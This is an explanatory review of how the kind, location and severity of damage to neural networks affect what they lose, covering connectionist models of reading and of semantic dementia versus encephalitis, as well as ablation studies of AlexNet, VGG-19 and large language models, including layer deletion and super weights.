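Scoring answers only as right or wrong hides another difference. A total that has drifted to zero gives an activation of 0.5, so the output is undecided. A random walk can carry the total past zero. After 16 doses of noise, the irregular item has about a 10% chance of a total below −2.2, which would be a confident wrong answer.

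The argument also assumes that noise disturbs both classes of item equally. Additive weight noise has a larger effect on items with more active inputs, so a class of such items could fail early despite large margins. This was unlikely with Bullinaria and Chater's bit strings, because regular and exceptional strings both contain four 1s on average.

### Different rates of decline

Bullinaria later found, to his surprise, that the kind of damage did affect how fast regular and irregular items declined relative to each other. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, varying how often the irregular items appeared. He then removed units from some copies of the networks and severed connections in others.

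The clearest case came when each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as each regular one. With both unit removal and the severing of connections, light damage mostly harmed the regular items and heavy damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. But the two methods acted at different rates, so Bullinaria could choose an amount of each that produced opposite deficits. Testing each method at only one level might suggest that they damage different kinds of knowledge, although the full damage curves would show the same reversal in both.

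Such a careful balance of frequency and regularity may matter, at least for language, though Bullinaria wondered whether it was too artificial. Rare irregular words tend to drop out of use or become regular over time, so the irregular words that remain are mostly common.

### Making tea and coffee

Guest and colleagues tested the old assumption on a model in which the order of events matters. They trained 12 networks to make tea and coffee, using a design by Botvinick and Plaut. At each step, the network receives information about the objects in view and in hand, and produces the next action. Its hidden layer also receives its own previous activations, which serve as a memory of the steps so far.

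This memory matters most at the boundaries between subtasks. Both drinks need sugar, for instance, but after the sugar goes in, the coffee may still need cream while the tea is ready to drink. The sugar and spoon don't indicate whether to add cream or drink next, so the network has to rely on the trace of earlier steps in its hidden layer.

Guest and colleagues applied all five kinds of damage from their survey. Severing connections, removing units, adding noise to the weights and adding noise to the activations all produced the same errors at the boundaries between subtasks. With weight scaling, the network's only errors were omitted steps.

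Severing and unit removal weaken a unit's input on average, as scaling does, while the two kinds of noise leave the average unchanged. If this weakening caused the errors at boundaries, the effects of severing and removal should have resembled those of scaling. They resembled those of noise instead, which suggests that the errors come from random variation, present in all the kinds of damage except scaling. A random disturbance can push the hidden pattern for one drink towards the pattern for the other, so that the network continues with the wrong sequence. Weakening every signal in proportion is less likely to cause this switch, and may instead leave some actions too weak to occur.

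This result limits Bullinaria's advice to use scaling as a smooth substitute for removal. Scaling works for finding which outputs fall below a threshold first, but in the tea and coffee networks it would have hidden the most characteristic errors.

Guest and colleagues attribute the agreement among the other four lesions to the behaviour they measured. Errors at subtask boundaries don't depend directly on statistical differences between classes of training items, such as one class having more features than another. Such differences did make the kind of damage matter in their other case study, a model that names animals and artefacts.

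### The same lesion in a different place

Although the kind of damage made little difference in these models, its location could reverse the deficit. The clearest example is a version of the reading network that Plaut and Shallice trained on concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "justice". They gave the concrete words more features of meaning. In a 1995 paper, Plaut used this model to argue that double dissociations can occur without separate modules.

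Plaut removed connections at two sites in the network. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words. Removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed concrete words, but only when the damage was severe. Abstract words have too few features for the clean-up loop to help much, so they depend more on the direct route from the letters. For concrete words, the loop can repair a faulty signal from the direct route, unless the loop itself is damaged.

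Two patients show a similar contrast. PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. In the network, both classes of word used both routes and differed only in how much they relied on each, so this contrast need not mean that the brain stores the two classes separately.

Although damage to the two sites had different effects on average, a random lesion at either site could sometimes produce either deficit. This seems to strengthen Plaut's case against inferring modules, but each hidden and clean-up layer in this model had only ten units, so some of these reversals may be artefacts of the model's small size. The average difference is more convincing because the number of features explains it.

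Bullinaria accepts both the result and this explanation. He disputes only whether the two sites should count as modules, and points out that the word has no settled meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor takes a module to be innate, hard-wired and closed off from information elsewhere in the mind. Coltheart uses the term without requiring any of these properties. Plaut's two pathways are clearly not modules in Fodor's sense, but they might be on a looser definition, since damage to each has a distinct effect. Bullinaria suggests that modellers should describe what their networks do and avoid the word.

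That would settle the argument about Plaut's model, but not the question of whether a network without specialised pathways can show a double dissociation. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, had designed a network to show that it can. The network draws by repeatedly applying the equation

x(n+1) = λ x(n) (1 − x(n−1))

and plotting each new value against the one before. The number λ sets the strength of the feedback. If λ is below 2 the result is a spiral, and if it is above 2 the result is a loop. Ganis and Chater spread each part of the calculation over a group of units, so that no single unit had much influence and every unit took part in both drawings.

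Suppose the network draws spirals with λ = 1.95 and loops with λ = 2.05. Damage that removes more excitation than inhibition might reduce the feedback by 5%. This lowers the setting for loops to about 1.95, so the network draws spirals at both settings. Damage that removes more inhibition might raise the feedback by 5%, which turns the spirals into loops. The two kinds of damage cause opposite deficits, even though no units are dedicated to either drawing.

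Chater later argued for nearly the opposite conclusion. *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1996) challenges Müller's use of neural networks as examples of fully distributed systems that show double dissociations. Bullinaria has since conceded that such systems are possible, at least on some definitions of "module", because researchers can build a network to imitate any non-modular system that shows a double dissociation.

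The drawing network is a valid counterexample, but random damage would seldom produce both of its deficits if the network were large. Cutting many connections at random from a group that is excitatory overall almost always reduces the feedback, so the network would lose its loops and keep its spirals. It would lose its spirals only if the damage selected inhibitory connections, or if the network had strong positive and negative weights that nearly cancelled.

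## A model in which the kind of damage changed what was lost

Two brain diseases that destroy much the same tissue can leave people with different gaps in their knowledge. Semantic dementia slowly destroys the anterior temporal lobes, and people who have it gradually forget what all kinds of things are. Herpes simplex encephalitis, a sudden viral infection, damages largely the same region, but survivors who have trouble with meaning often know much less about living things than about manmade objects.

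Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, suggested that the difference might come from the kind of damage rather than its location. They produced both deficits in one trained network by severing connections in some simulations and adding noise to the weights in others. Guest and colleagues later found that the result also depends on what the network has learned.

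### Two groups of patients

Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested seven people with each disease. The two groups were about equally good at matching a spoken name to one of ten pictures, but they differed when they had to name pictures themselves. These are the average scores:

| Test | Encephalitis | Semantic dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a word to a picture | 90% | 86% |
| Naming animals | 72% | 48% |
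| Naming artefacts | 93% | 44% |
| Giving specific names for animals, such as "kingfisher" | 28% | 26% |
| Giving specific names for artefacts, such as "Rolls Royce" | 34% | 27% |

On a longer naming test, six of the seven encephalitis patients named artefacts significantly better than animals. None of the four people with semantic dementia who took the test did. Earlier studies with suitable controls had likewise found worse knowledge of living things in only one of 30 people with semantic dementia.

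### Severing and noise in one network

The network had three groups of units. Visual units stood for what an object looks like, and verbal units stood for its names and for statements about it. A group of semantic units, often called the hub, connected the two. Activation could flow in both directions, so a picture could call up a name and vice versa. No hub unit had an assigned meaning, and all of them took part in representing every item.

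The network learned 30 animals and 30 artefacts, each group divided into six categories of five. Members of the same category shared many features. Animals from different categories, such as birds and fish, still shared many features, but artefacts from different categories, such as cars and boats, shared few.

After training the model, Lambon Ralph and colleagues damaged the connections into, out of and within the hub. To imitate semantic dementia, they cut a growing share of these connections. To imitate encephalitis, they added a random number to each weight, drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero. The widest range was −1.45 to 1.45, which gives a standard deviation of 0.84. The trained weights had a standard deviation of 0.93, so the heaviest noise varied almost as much as the weights.

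They ran 25 lesions at each level of damage and averaged the results. Severing impaired the naming of animals and artefacts about equally. Noise impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts, and the gap was about as large as in the encephalitis patients.

### Dimming and distortion

Lambon Ralph and colleagues described severing as "dimming" the network's representations and noise as "distorting" them. A dimmed signal is too weak to drive the units it reaches, while a distorted one is still strong but pushes those units in partly wrong directions.

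Distortion should impair knowledge of animals more because their patterns in the hub are closer together. Suppose the patterns for fox and dog are 1 unit apart, while those for car and boat are 3 units apart. A disturbance of 0.8 towards the neighbouring pattern moves the fox pattern past the halfway point, so the network outputs "dog". The same disturbance leaves the car pattern well short of halfway, so the network still identifies it correctly.

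Dimming was expected to cause about as many errors for animals as for artefacts, though for different reasons. Animals resemble one another, so their attractors together form a broad basin that the network can reach even with a weak signal, but it may then settle on the wrong animal. Artefacts have no such shared basin, so a weak signal may not bring the network close enough to any attractor to activate a name. Lambon Ralph and colleagues acknowledged that severing connections also distorts the signal somewhat, because some of the lost connections carried important information.

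The researchers had chosen noise after seeing the patients' results, because they expected it to impair knowledge of animals more, so the match between network and patients was weak evidence on its own. They then tested three predictions.

They predicted that people with semantic dementia would name fewer pictures than encephalitis patients with equally good comprehension. The patients did differ in this way, but the naming scores that inspired the model already showed the difference.

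Lambon Ralph and colleagues' prediction about errors was more informative. They expected distortion to lead to wrong names from the same domain, such as "dog" for a fox, and dimming to lead to silence or a general answer, such as "animal". The patients' errors differed as predicted, but the researchers compared only the four best namers with semantic dementia and the four worst with encephalitis, so that the groups would have similar naming accuracy.

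Finally, they predicted that the encephalitis patients' advantage for artefacts would shrink when the patients had to give specific names. Makes of car resemble one another closely, as breeds of dog do, so both domains should be crowded. The advantage fell to six percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Very low scores can't fully explain the drop, because the best patient named exactly half of the items in each domain. But the test had only 14 animals and 14 artefacts, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

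### Two training sets, four kinds of damage

Guest and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other training sets, called the "software set" and the "template set" here. The software set came with software released by McClelland, who helped create the original model. Guest and colleagues generated the template set from a template in a 2004 paper by Rogers and colleagues, which gives the probability that members of each category have each feature.

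Each set contained 48 items, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects. Each item was a pattern over 216 features: 40 name, 64 visual and 112 verbal units. In both sets, items most resembled others in their own category, and animals had little in common with artefacts.

They trained 20 networks on each set, differing only in their random starting weights, and damaged each network ten times at every level. They used four kinds of damage: severing up to 50% of the connections, adding noise drawn from ranges of up to ±1.00, removing hub units, and multiplying the weights by factors between 0.75 and 0.55. They chose that range of factors because performance outside it was always near perfect or near zero.

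To test naming, they switched on an item's visual features for two processing steps, then removed this input and let the network run for five more. The most active name unit counted as the answer if its activation was above 0.5.

Guest and colleagues plotted naming accuracy against damage and measured the area between the curves for artefacts and animals. A positive area means the damage impaired the naming of animals more, and a negative area means it impaired the naming of artefacts more. The table gives 95% confidence intervals based on the 20 networks for each set.

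| Damage | Software set | Harmed more | Template set | Harmed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severing connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | Neither | −0.022 to −0.016 | Artefacts |
| Weight noise | +0.068 to +0.079 | Animals | +0.014 to +0.026 | Animals |
| Removing hub units | +0.001 to +0.014 | Animals, slightly | −0.019 to −0.006 | Artefacts |
| Weight scaling | +0.007 to +0.014 | Animals | −0.017 to −0.011 | Artefacts |

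The size of an area depends on how the experimenter measures the damage, so comparing the two sets within a row is safer than comparing different rows. A later passage in the paper describes weight scaling as harming artefacts more than animals with both sets. That must be a mistake, because the intervals and the paper's description of the damage curves both show more harm to animals with the software set.

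With the software set, the networks reproduced the original contrast. Severing connections caused a general loss, while noise impaired performance on animals more than on artefacts. With the template set, noise still impaired performance on animals more, though less severely. Severing connections, however, impaired performance on artefacts more. Some patients have particular difficulty with artefacts, but this is not the usual pattern in semantic dementia. A modeller who had used only the template set would have had no reason to link severed connections with that disease.

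Neither set was the one Lambon Ralph and colleagues used, so their result still stands for their own 60 items. But all three sets drew on the same research into the features people list for familiar objects. The account of the two diseases therefore depends on details of the training items that the idea of dimming and distortion doesn't specify.

Guest and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Training for four times as long on the template set gave qualitatively the same results, as did doubling or halving the learning rate with a matching change in training time. They also generated 19 more sets from the template and trained one network on each of the 20 sets. Severing still generally harmed artefacts more, and noise generally harmed animals more.

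### Similar animals with many features

Birds and mammals are more alike in the software training set than in the template training set, both within each category and between the two. They also have more features in the software set, about 42 on average compared with 36. Artefacts have about 25 or 26 features in both sets.

Crowding in the hub doesn't explain the different results by itself. Guest and colleagues measured the average distance between attractors and found that animals were packed more tightly than artefacts with both sets:

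| Training set | Distance between animals | Distance between artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Software set | 4.08 | 4.20 |
| Template set | 4.24 | 4.35 |

The gap is almost the same in both rows, so it can't easily explain the opposite results. All the attractors were further apart with the template set, which should have protected both domains.

Guest and colleagues then made more training sets to separate the effect of similarity from that of the number of features. In one, they scrambled all the features except the names, so that items no longer resembled one another but animals still had more features than artefacts. Severing harmed artefacts more, while noise harmed the two domains about equally.

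In another set, the two domains had similar numbers of features, and only the artefacts resembled one another. Severing and noise now both harmed artefacts more. Similarity therefore seems to make items vulnerable to both kinds of damage, while having more features seems to protect them against severing but not against noise.

This would explain both original sets. In the software set, the animals' extra features protect them from severing, but their similarity cancels the benefit, so the two domains decline together. In the template set, the animals are less alike, so the extra features give them an advantage. Noise removes the protection of the extra features in both sets and leaves the disadvantage of similarity.

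Two attempts to make the template set more like the software set fit this explanation. When Guest and colleagues added shared features to make the animals more alike, each animal ended up with about 45 features, and the results changed little. When they made the animals more alike but kept the number of features near 40, they reproduced the software set's results. In their main paper, they attribute the second result to the increase in features, but the animals had also become more similar, so it can't be attributed to the increase alone.

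The variance formula for weight noise suggests why extra features might fail to protect against noise, although this is an inference that Guest and colleagues do not make. Additive noise disturbs a unit's input in proportion to the square root of the number of active inputs. If all of an item's features are active and the noise in each weight ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, a hub unit's input in the software set would have a standard deviation of 1.87 for an average animal and 1.45 for an average artefact, which is 29% higher for the animal. In the template set the difference would be 19%, which is consistent with noise doing less selective harm there.

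Severing a connection matters less when many features drive the same unit. Extra features might therefore protect knowledge of animals from severing but not from noise, because the extra disturbance under noise cancels the protection. The results from the scrambled set fit this prediction. But the formula can't give the size of the effect, because it covers only one step of processing and the naming test began with visual features alone.

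### Problems with dimming

The basin explanation attributes the effect of the kind of damage to the network's attractors. To test this, Guest and colleagues trained 300 feedforward networks on each of the same two sets. Noise again impaired the identification of living things more, while severing connections impaired the identification of artefacts more. The kind of damage can therefore matter even in a network without attractors. Guest and colleagues suggest that the important factors are the structure of the training items and the need to compress 216 features into 64 hidden units.

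Guest and colleagues also questioned whether severing connections reduces activation throughout a network. It would if most of the weights were positive, but only about half of theirs were, and the average weight in each part of their network was between about −0.05 and +0.05. In the original network, the average weight was −0.176, which is slightly inhibitory.

This objection is only partly right. A unit that should be on must receive more excitation than inhibition from its active inputs, even if its weights are evenly balanced overall. Suppose a name unit has a bias of −2 and receives excitation of 10 and inhibition of 5. Its total input is 3, which gives an activation of 0.95. Severing 30% of its connections reduces the excitation to 7 and the inhibition to 3.5, on average. The total falls to 1.5 and the activation to about 0.82. Severing has therefore weakened the unit's input as well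 as making it less predictable.

Weight scaling is a better test because it adds no random variation. If dimming causes a general loss, scaling should harm performance on animals and artefacts equally, but it harmed animals more with the software set and artefacts more with the template set. These effects were small, and across the 20 versions of the template set the average effect of scaling was less than one standard deviation from zero. Still, neither of the two main sets showed the equal loss that the dimming account requires.

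### Matching the severity of damage

Lambon Ralph and colleagues matched the networks by behaviour, because there is no obvious way to decide how much noise equals the loss of 20% of the connections. They presented a name to a network, recorded the pattern in its hub, and then showed it eight pictures in turn. The picture whose hub pattern was most similar to the name's counted as the network's choice. For each patient, they chose the level of damage at which the network's score on this task was closest to the patient's. They then tested naming without adjusting anything else.

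This is much better than comparing arbitrary amounts of damage, but it has limits. Three of the 14 patients had perfect scores on the matching task, and Guest and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to match a damaged network to such a patient. Equal scores on one task also don't guarantee equal severity on another. The encephalitis patients named far more pictures than the people with semantic dementia, so the comparison between animals and artefacts was made at different levels of naming accuracy. A gap between two kinds of item tends to shrink as both scores approach zero or 100%.

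Guest and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole damage curves. But a single area can mislead if the curves cross, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. It helps to report the curves as well as the area.

Very severe damage can also create differences that have little to do with knowledge. Guest and colleagues rebuilt another model, by Tyler and colleagues, which stored 16 objects as patterns of 24 features. Severing and noise had different effects only when the damage was extreme, for instance when more than 75% of the connections were gone. A network that had lost all its connections produced the same output for every item, always a living thing. This output came from the surviving biases, which reflected how often each feature occurred in the training set. The network therefore still named one living thing correctly and no artefacts, although it could no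 longer respond to its input.

Repeating lesions is as important as matching their severity. The 25 lesions per level in the original study reduced the risk that an unlucky choice of connections would decide the result. Guest and colleagues used 200 lesions per level for each training set, spread over 20 networks, which also accounted for differences in starting weights.

But neither precaution shows whether a result will hold for other training items. With the original template set, removing hub units harmed artefacts more, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Across 20 sets from the same template, the average area was −0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the direction of the effect varied between sets. The narrow interval showed only that networks trained on the same list of items behave alike.

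### When one resource serves two tasks

Even a fair comparison at one level of damage can suggest separate systems where there is only one. If two tasks depend on the same resource in different ways, the better-preserved task can change as the resource runs out. Bullinaria calls the result a resource artefact. For example, the resource might be the share of a network's hidden units that still work:

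| Resource left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% correct | 70% correct |
| 30% | 10% correct | 40% correct |

A mildly damaged network does better on task A than on task B, and a severely damaged one does better on B than on A. The mildly damaged network is still better than the other at both tasks, as one would expect if the tasks share a resource, even though the pattern looks like a double dissociation. The evidence for separate systems would be stronger if each network outperformed the other on one task, because that can't happen if only one resource is involved and losing more of it never helps.

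It can happen in a single distributed network, though, if the experimenter uses two kinds of damage, as Bullinaria did when he compared removing units with severing connections. To look for such cases systematically, he varied the ratio of irregular to regular item frequency over five orders of magnitude.

For each ratio and kind of damage, he recorded the largest lead in accuracy that each type of item had over the other as performance fell from 100% to zero.

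Damage mostly harmed the irregular items when they were relatively rare, and the regular items when irregular ones were extremely common. At ratios near 30, he found large gaps in both directions, and he wrote that with a suitable ratio "it is possible to get any dissociation we want". The balance between the two directions also depended on whether he removed units or severed connections.

He used the largest gap because the best-known patients tend to be those with the clearest dissociations. That makes sense when modelling published cases, but selecting striking cases can exaggerate the difference between two kinds of damage. The critical ratio also doesn't apply directly to real words, because it depends on how regular the regular items are, and his were unusually regular.

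Like regularity and frequency, similarity and number of features push in opposite directions in the naming network, and the kind of damage affects the balance between them. Bullinaria had to look for a narrow range of frequencies, whereas in the naming network noise harmed the naming of animals more than severing did with both main training sets.

### Relearning after the damage

Lambon Ralph and colleagues had mentioned another possible explanation in 2007. Semantic dementia keeps destroying brain tissue, but encephalitis does its damage quickly, and treatment usually stops it. All their encephalitis patients had left hospital at least 18 months earlier, which gave their brains time to adapt. The strong but distorted signals in the noisy network might therefore represent a damaged system that had relearned some of what it lost.

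In *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017) developed this idea and no longer used noise to represent encephalitis. They based the layout of their network on brain scans. A central hub represented the anterior temporal lobes, and other groups of units handled vision, speech, the function of objects and the movements needed to use them. They trained 15 networks on 24 animals and 24 tools.

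To simulate semantic dementia, they severed between 10% and 100% of the hub's connections and tested the networks immediately. To simulate encephalitis, they did the same but then retrained the damaged networks on the original items. The networks named animals only very slightly worse than artefacts before this retraining, but substantially worse afterwards.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Artefacts have functions and associated movements, so the undamaged parts of the network that handle these can help it relearn artefacts, but not animals. Animals also resemble one another more, which makes it harder for a damaged hub to relearn the differences between them.

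Retraining widened the gap after severe damage, because the networks recovered their knowledge of artefacts faster, but narrowed it after mild damage, as knowledge of animals caught up. Chen and colleagues found the same interaction between time and severity in 19 published cases of encephalitis, using the time between illness and testing as a measure of relearning. Four patients with more than one test also fitted the pattern, while patients with other kinds of brain damage did not.

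This is better evidence than a match to average naming scores, because the model predicted how the deficit would change. But time since an illness measures relearning only roughly. The 19 cases also came from studies of people with unequal knowledge of living and nonliving things, so they may not represent encephalitis patients in general.

Bullinaria had already warned that relearning can change the apparent effect of a lesion. Further training usually increases an existing advantage, because items that a network first learned easily are also easier to relearn. When frequency and regularity favour different items, relearning can turn a double dissociation into a single one, or the reverse. It could also reverse an individual patient's deficit. Two networks with identical lesions may therefore perform differently only because one was retrained after the damage.

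Chen and colleagues think relearning is only part of the explanation. Scans suggest that encephalitis may do extra damage to connections on the outer side of the temporal lobe. When they severed more of the matching connections in their network, the disadvantage for animals grew. With milder lesions, it was clear even before retraining.

Severing connections elsewhere, within and between the groups of units that link vision to the function of objects, caused the opposite deficit: it impaired performance on artefacts more than on animals. Patients can show the same deficit after surgeons remove a tumour from the corresponding part of the brain. Guest and colleagues had produced a disadvantage for artefacts by changing the training items without moving the lesion, so we can't tell from the deficit alone which explanation applies to a particular patient.

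## Which damage large trained networks tolerate

Deep networks usually tolerate a lot of random damage, but removing one particular weight out of billions can make some language models fail completely. The cognitive models of reading and naming had only a few hundred units, so findings from them may not apply to networks of this size.

### AlexNet, layer by layer

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first five layers are convolutional, which means each unit is a filter, a small set of weights applied at every position in the image. Losing a filter therefore removes one feature at every position. The last three layers are dense, which means each unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer.

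Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, damaged a trained AlexNet one layer at a time. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses. Severing half of the weights into a layer had very different effects depending on the layer:

| Layer damaged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1% |
| First convolutional layer | 26.9% |
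| Second convolutional layer | 60.7% |
| Third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer | At least 70.8% |

The first two dense layers tolerated even more damage. Cutting 80% of the weights into either one reduced the network's accuracy by less than 5%. AlexNet's designers had trained these layers with dropout, which turns off random units at each training step, so the layers had in effect been trained to work while damaged.

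Removing a share of a layer's units almost always did more harm than severing the same share of its weights. When Cheney and colleagues severed weights in the second to fifth layers, accuracy stayed high until many were severed, then dropped steeply. When they removed filters from those layers, accuracy fell almost in a straight line. In the first layer, severing weights lowered accuracy almost in a straight line, while removing filters did most of its harm early on, and the network lost over 70% of its accuracy when 30% of the filters were removed.

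Cheney and colleagues suggest that filters in the higher layers receive redundant information, since several lower-level features can indicate the same thing, whereas first-layer filters receive only pixels. The number of incoming weights probably matters too. Each third-layer filter has 2,304, compared with 363 in the first layer, so random cuts should disturb its total less. First-layer filters also tend to compare neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values, so large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel until random cuts upset the balance.

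Each of the output layer's 1,000 units stands for one category, so removing 30% of them makes 30% of the categories unavailable. Damage to this local code, which has no spares, produces a straight line much like the one for filters in the middle layers. Cheney and colleagues take the filters' line as support for the idea that each filter carries its own feature. But a shared code with varied margins can produce the same line, as the three-code example showed.

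They also added noise to every weight in a layer, with a standard deviation equal to that of the layer's own weights. Beyond the second convolutional layer, this reduced accuracy by less than 6%, which is roughly what we would expect from the severing results. Compared with adding this noise, severing half the weights halves both a unit's average input and the typical size of the random error. The error is therefore about equally large relative to the signal in both cases, and severing caused a similar loss of up to 10.5%.

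### Memorised labels and selective units

Two networks with the same design can differ in robustness because of what they have learned. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks on data with some of the labels shuffled. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorising it. When the researchers silenced units in random order, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy on the training images sooner than networks trained on true labels. They were also more sensitive to noise added to their activations.

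The difference also appeared without false labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood unit removal better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues reason that memorising uses more of a network's capacity and leaves less of it spare, so a random lesion is more likely to hit something the network needs.

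Morcos and colleagues found that memorising networks trained with dropout withstood unit removal up to about the share of units that dropout had silenced during training, and began to fail soon after that point. They point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information to a few other units, and that training does not encourage more copies than are needed. If performance stays flat as the first units are removed, the reason may therefore be that other units hold the same information.

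They also tested whether the units that respond most selectively are the ones that matter most. Their measure of selectivity compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. One that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

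A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm caused by silencing it was only 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm performance.

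This result counts against the assumption that a unit with an obvious preference must be essential, but it doesn't rule out local codes, because a selective unit may have duplicates. The measure also detects only preferences for whole classes, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. A unit that responds to wheels would look unselective if the classes included cars, lorries and bicycles.

### When two losses exceed their sum

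An experimenter should be able to detect spare units by removing them together. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it classified 94.6% of handwritten digits correctly.

Single units in the first layer differed greatly in importance. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mainly because the network then misclassified most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points and mostly affected 1s. For four of the 20 units, removal had little effect. One removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7 points, presumably because that unit had been causing the network to misclassify some 5s.

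Removing two units together could do more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. In the most striking case, removing both units made the network misclassify more than half of the 6s that it still classified correctly with either unit removed alone. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy.

However, thresholds can produce the same result without redundancy. Suppose an output needs a total input of 2.2 and receives 3.0, including 0.5 from a unit that detects the loop of a 6 and 0.5 from another that detects its stem. Losing either unit leaves 2.5, which is enough, but losing both leaves 2.0, which isn't. A joint loss larger than the sum of the individual losses shows only that both units support the same answer. To establish redundancy, an experimenter would also have to show that they carry the same information.

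Meyes and colleagues then tested VGG-19, an image-recognition network with 19 layers of weights. They removed groups of similar filters rather than random ones, which is a harder test because it tends to remove a filter and its nearest substitutes together. Two layers were much more vulnerable than the rest. In another layer, removing 25% of the filters had almost the same effect as removing 10%.

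The damaged networks also relearned quickly. When VGG-19 lost a quarter of the filters in either of the two vulnerable layers, one pass through the training data brought it within one percentage point of its original accuracy. It came within four points even after repeated rounds of damage and retraining had left only about 20% of a layer's filters. Meyes and colleagues therefore found that the network had far more filters than the task required, though the remaining filters may have learned during retraining to do work they weren't doing before.

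### Removing whole layers from language models

Large language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with its own hidden units. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. If x_l is the stream entering layer l, and f_l(x_l) is what the layer adds, the next layer receives

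x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Each layer l in a residual network adds its output to its input, x_l, and passes the sum to the next layer. Deleting layer l sends x_l on unchanged, so the next layer's input lacks only that one addition, and little changes if the addition was small. AlexNet's layers replace their input instead of adding to it, so when Cheney and colleagues cut every connection into a layer, accuracy fell to chance.

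In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues found the block of consecutive layers across which the residual stream changed direction least, deleted it, and briefly retrained the remaining layers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until they had deleted a large share of the layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after they removed about half the layers in Llama 2 models and about a fifth in Qwen models.

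The average error in predicting the next token, however, rose smoothly through the same range. A model keeps getting a multiple-choice question right until a wrong option scores higher than the correct one, so its accuracy doesn't show the gradual decline before that point. The effect of the same damage on the same model can therefore look sudden or gradual, depending on the test.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also from 2024, Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models still made 72% to 95% of their original predictions. The first layer was a clear exception, as it was in AlexNet.

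*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the smaller effect of later layers to the way most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer but not afterwards. The stream keeps growing as layers add to it, so each new addition changes it proportionally less. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts found that layers in the second half of several recent models contributed much less than those in the first half, and that skipping them had much less effect on the output.

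How much damage a network appears to tolerate depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can lose most of their later layers and still do well when they only have to score given answers. It also finds that the middle and later layers are essential for reasoning when models have to write their own answers. Deleting layers therefore impairs some abilities more than others, which a single multiple-choice test would miss. Tolerance of missing layers also doesn't show that knowledge is spread through all of them, because a fact stored entirely in the early layers would survive the loss of later ones.

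### The weight that ruins a model

Some parts of a language model are as indispensable as the toy network's only output unit. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues set a single weight to zero in an early MLP of Llama-7B, a model with about 6.7 billion weights. Average accuracy on a group of standard tests fell from about 70% to 35%, roughly what guessing would achieve, and the model could no longer write sensible text. When they removed 7,000 other unusually large weights instead, accuracy stayed at about 69%. They called the critical weight a super weight and found no more than a handful in any model they examined.

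The super weight matters largely because it creates a very large activation early in the network, which persists through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored this activation, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), by Sun and colleagues, reports that a few activations can be as much as 100,000 times larger than a typical one and keep nearly the same value whatever the input. Setting four of them to zero destroyed the performance of Llama-2-7B, but fixing them at their average values did no measurable harm.

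These activations therefore work much like a bias. The rest of the network relies on a large constant that carries no information about any particular word or fact. A researcher who ranked parts of the network by how much harm removing them causes would put these activations first, although they store almost none of what the model has learned.

This weakness isn't inevitable in transformers. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets a model reduce its attention output, and models trained with the gate had much smaller massive activations. The researchers link these activations to attention sinks, in which attention concentrates on the first token when there is nothing useful to attend to. A model with the gate can reduce the output instead.

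### Random and targeted damage

Random damage is a poor way to find a super weight. Removing a random 1% of Llama-7B's weights deletes about 67 million of them but has only a 1% chance of including the critical one. A set of 25 such lesions would miss it entirely 78% of the time. If exactly one lesion hit it and lowered accuracy by 35 points, average accuracy across all 25 would fall by only 1.4 points, so the average curve could look smooth even though losing that one weight is catastrophic.

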